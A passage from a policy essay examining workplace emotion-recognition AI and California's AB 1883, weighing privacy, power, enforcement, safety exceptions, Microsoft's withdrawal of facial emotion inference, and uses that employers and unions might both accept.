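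One answer is that Leila can see when Tom notices her mood. She can explain, change the subject or leave the room, and Tom will have forgotten most of it in a month. The device monitors everyone continuously, keeps records and gives her no sign of what it has inferred. The difference is partly one of degree, and a manager who kept a secret notebook on his staff's moods would deserve much the same criticism. Oakland Privacy says that how people feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of". Andalibi goes further and argues that privacy over one's feelings should be a civil right, which extends the legal scholar Danielle Citron's case for a right to "intimate privacy". If she is right, employers shouldn't be able to offer workers a bonus for access to their feelings. Someone who sees privacy as one good among others may find nothing wrong with that exchange if the price is fair.

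**The law could ban the misuse instead.** On this view, Tom wronged Leila by using her fear to hold down her pay, and the law should forbid that use but allow the device. This is close to the business coalition's idea of guardrails, and it would preserve any good that managers do with the readings.

This proposal would be hard to enforce because misuse leaves little trace. An offer of 2% looks like ordinary bargaining. EPIC warns that an employer could dismiss workers who are organising and cite a risk score for dissatisfaction as its reason. A labour inspector would have to prove what the employer was thinking. If the readings themselves were banned, the inspector would only need to show that the employer had used the software, which contracts and software settings can prove.

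The local governments' point about due process is somewhat persuasive here. If a county must hold a hearing before it dismisses an employee, she has less to fear from a manager who knows she is unhappy. But due process does not stop that manager from passing her over for an interesting project, and it does not protect her privacy.

**Showing employers only team averages** would protect individuals in a large team, and would have prevented Tom from singling out Leila, but it wouldn't remove the employer's power over the group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces the Labor Federation's claim that Perceptyx, a company that analyses employee surveys and other data, said it could build a "union vulnerability index" to show which groups were most likely to unionise. Such an index doesn't identify individuals and needn't involve emotion inference. An accurate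 average of anger at each warehouse would serve the same purpose, because head office could send anti-union consultants to the angriest site without knowing how any one person there felt.

A ban on inferring emotions seems to overrule workers who want the help, such as the survey respondent who hoped for an early warning of a relapse. Letting workers choose would avoid this, but an employer who can see who declined may draw conclusions from the refusal. EPIC adds that some workers have to use company equipment at home or install intrusive apps on their own phones.

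The objection holds for tools that only the worker controls. If an employee buys an app that tracks her stress, and her employer can't even learn that she uses it, the employer isn't inferring anything. Even an employer that pays for such an app gains no power from it if the employer receives no reports. EPIC would still argue that the app doesn't work, but that is part of the argument from error.

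HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of ‘emotional AI’ at work* quotes Emine Akar of the Institute for the Future of Work warning that machines may "begin to discipline us", altering behaviour and emotional life in ways people don't see. She thinks this is different from the way every job shapes how people feel. Nurses learn to stay calm and teachers learn patience, and few people consider that harmful.

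Ifländer and colleagues give the most developed version of this worry. They describe "affective self-alienation", in which a person's feelings gradually come to reflect what a system rewards instead of her own experience. Suppose software praises a call-center agent for months whenever she sounds cheerful with rude callers. She may stop feeling irritated, and because she recognized abusive calls by her irritation, she may also stop noticing the abuse. Ifländer and colleagues compare this to what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which people form when they come to want only what their circumstances allow.

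The theory is hard to test because, as Ifländer and colleagues accept, the altered feelings may seem authentic to the person who has them. An agent who says she has become more patient and is glad of it could count as a success or as a victim. The argument requires only the more modest claim that people whose emotions are being read control their faces and voices and find it tiring. That claim is much better supported, since workers have described this experience.

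**Safety can matter more than privacy.** Suppose a perfect device could detect that a crane operator was about to panic and stop the crane before anyone underneath was hurt. Most people would want it installed. EPIC says that these systems harm privacy and autonomy even when they work, but it opposes a safety exception largely because the systems fail and alternatives exist. If the device were perfect and no alternative would do, EPIC's refusal to allow any exception would be very hard to defend. Concerns about privacy and power could still justify limits on how the crane company uses the device. It could stop the crane and alert the operator without storing the reading or reporting it to a manager.

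### Why Microsoft withdrew

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its face-analysis service would no longer infer emotional states. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that experts inside and outside Microsoft had pointed to the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of applying the inferences across uses, regions and groups of people, and heightened privacy concerns. Sarah Bird, who worked on the company's responsible AI products, added that customers could misuse such features and expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services.

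New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft withdrew the service's estimates of gender and age at the same time. It kept the technology for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. The exception makes sense under the argument from power, because an app that tells a blind employee that a colleague is smiling gives him information everyone else in the room already has. An employer that scores the smile gains an advantage over the colleague.

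Campaigners can fairly cite the withdrawal as evidence that a large supplier found the objections serious. But Microsoft's Azure cloud service still offers sentiment analysis of text. Sarcasm and dialect also make text hard to interpret across groups, although Microsoft could reply that classifying a sentence as negative claims less than reading anger in a face. An employer that runs the analysis on staff messages raises the same privacy concern.

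The withdrawal also did not remove the technology from the market, since customers who still want it can go to other companies. General-purpose AI models will label the emotion in a photograph when a user asks. Interactions mentions CallFinder, which analyses the emotions of both agents and customers during calls. The committee quotes Affectiva's claim on its website that combining facial analysis with brain activity, heart rate and other signals gives a "complete and nuanced understanding of human behavior, actions, and thoughts".

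### What the two sides dispute

Some of the disagreement is about facts that research could settle. Faces and voices carry some information about feelings, but too little for confident judgements about individuals. The evidence therefore supports neither EPIC's verdict on inferring emotions from faces, "Put simply, it doesn't work", nor Affectiva's promise of access to people's thoughts. The two sides also lack good figures on how common the software is. EPIC says that more than half of large American employers had adopted emotion recognition by 2023, which is close to the upper limit that the OECD's survey of managers implies.

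People even disagreed about what AB 1883 said. On 4 September 2026, after the bill had passed, the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) described it as severely restraining productivity monitoring and letting employees sue. The final text does not severely restrain productivity monitoring, and only one ambiguous phrase might let employees sue. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) described a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data, which is narrower than the actual law. The official Senate analysis of 24 August still printed letters from both sides about earlier drafts. Supporters praised limits on gait and face recognition that were no longer in the bill, and local governments objected to a threat to cameras and ID badges that had largely been removed.

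Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. One is about who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete. EPIC would forbid the software because nobody has shown that it works, while the business coalition would allow it except where somebody can point to a specific harm. Governor Newsom leaned towards the coalition's view in 2025, when he vetoed an earlier bill on automated management. According to HR Brew, he complained that it failed "to directly address incidents of misuse". A year later he signed AB 1883, which bans the inference whether or not anyone misuses it.

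Another question is whether a protection that few workers may ever need is worth its cost. The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that enforcing AB 1883 would cost the state about $2.5 million a year. The answer depends partly on how many employers infer emotions, and partly on a value judgment about how much a worker's control over her feelings is worth.

### Uses that both sides might accept

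The two sides disagree less than their letters suggest. The business coalition's list of six uses does not include scoring applicants' enthusiasm, setting pay by tone of voice or ranking staff by mood. Vendors do sell software for such purposes, and lobbyists naturally choose their most presentable examples. But when employers had to name the uses they most wanted to protect, they left out the ones that the two arguments most clearly count against.

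Safety tools that don't infer emotion, such as drowsiness cameras, loudness alarms and emergency roll-calls, should be the easiest to agree on. The Labor Federation backed AB 1883 to the end, although the bill lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety". Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, welcomed the governor's decisions on the unions' AI bills and told Johnson that the remaining work concerned health care and human oversight.

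Private coaching is more contentious. The European Commission would permit it if nobody who manages the employee sees the results. EPIC distrusts such products, citing Retorio, which now sells coaching for customer service staff. Retorio says its AI falls outside the EU's rules because it is only "checking facial expressions". EPIC answers that telling employees what emotion others may see in their faces amounts to emotion recognition. But software does best at advising people on how they come across, because observers' labels are the right standard for that task. If a trainee practises on a fictional customer and the program deletes her results when she logs off, her employer gains no new power over her. Unions would mainly worry that the employer might later ask for the results, so access would have to be technically impossible as well as forbidden.

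Searching messages for bullying divides people who otherwise agree. It could protect junior staff from a cruel manager, but the same search could find employees angry enough to organise. An employer could reduce that risk by searching for threats and insults, which are conduct, rather than anger. It could also let an outside investigator see the flagged messages before any manager does.

For uses beyond these, Andalibi proposes in Interactions that the US Patent and Trademark Office require applicants to report how they evaluated their technology, in which populations and with what results. The office would also require audits before anyone deploys the technology, much as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. The patent office is an odd choice, because a patent only lets its owner stop others from using an invention, and a company could sell its product without one. A labour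 or product-safety regulator could apply the same test to everything on the market, and vendors confident in their software would have little reason to object.
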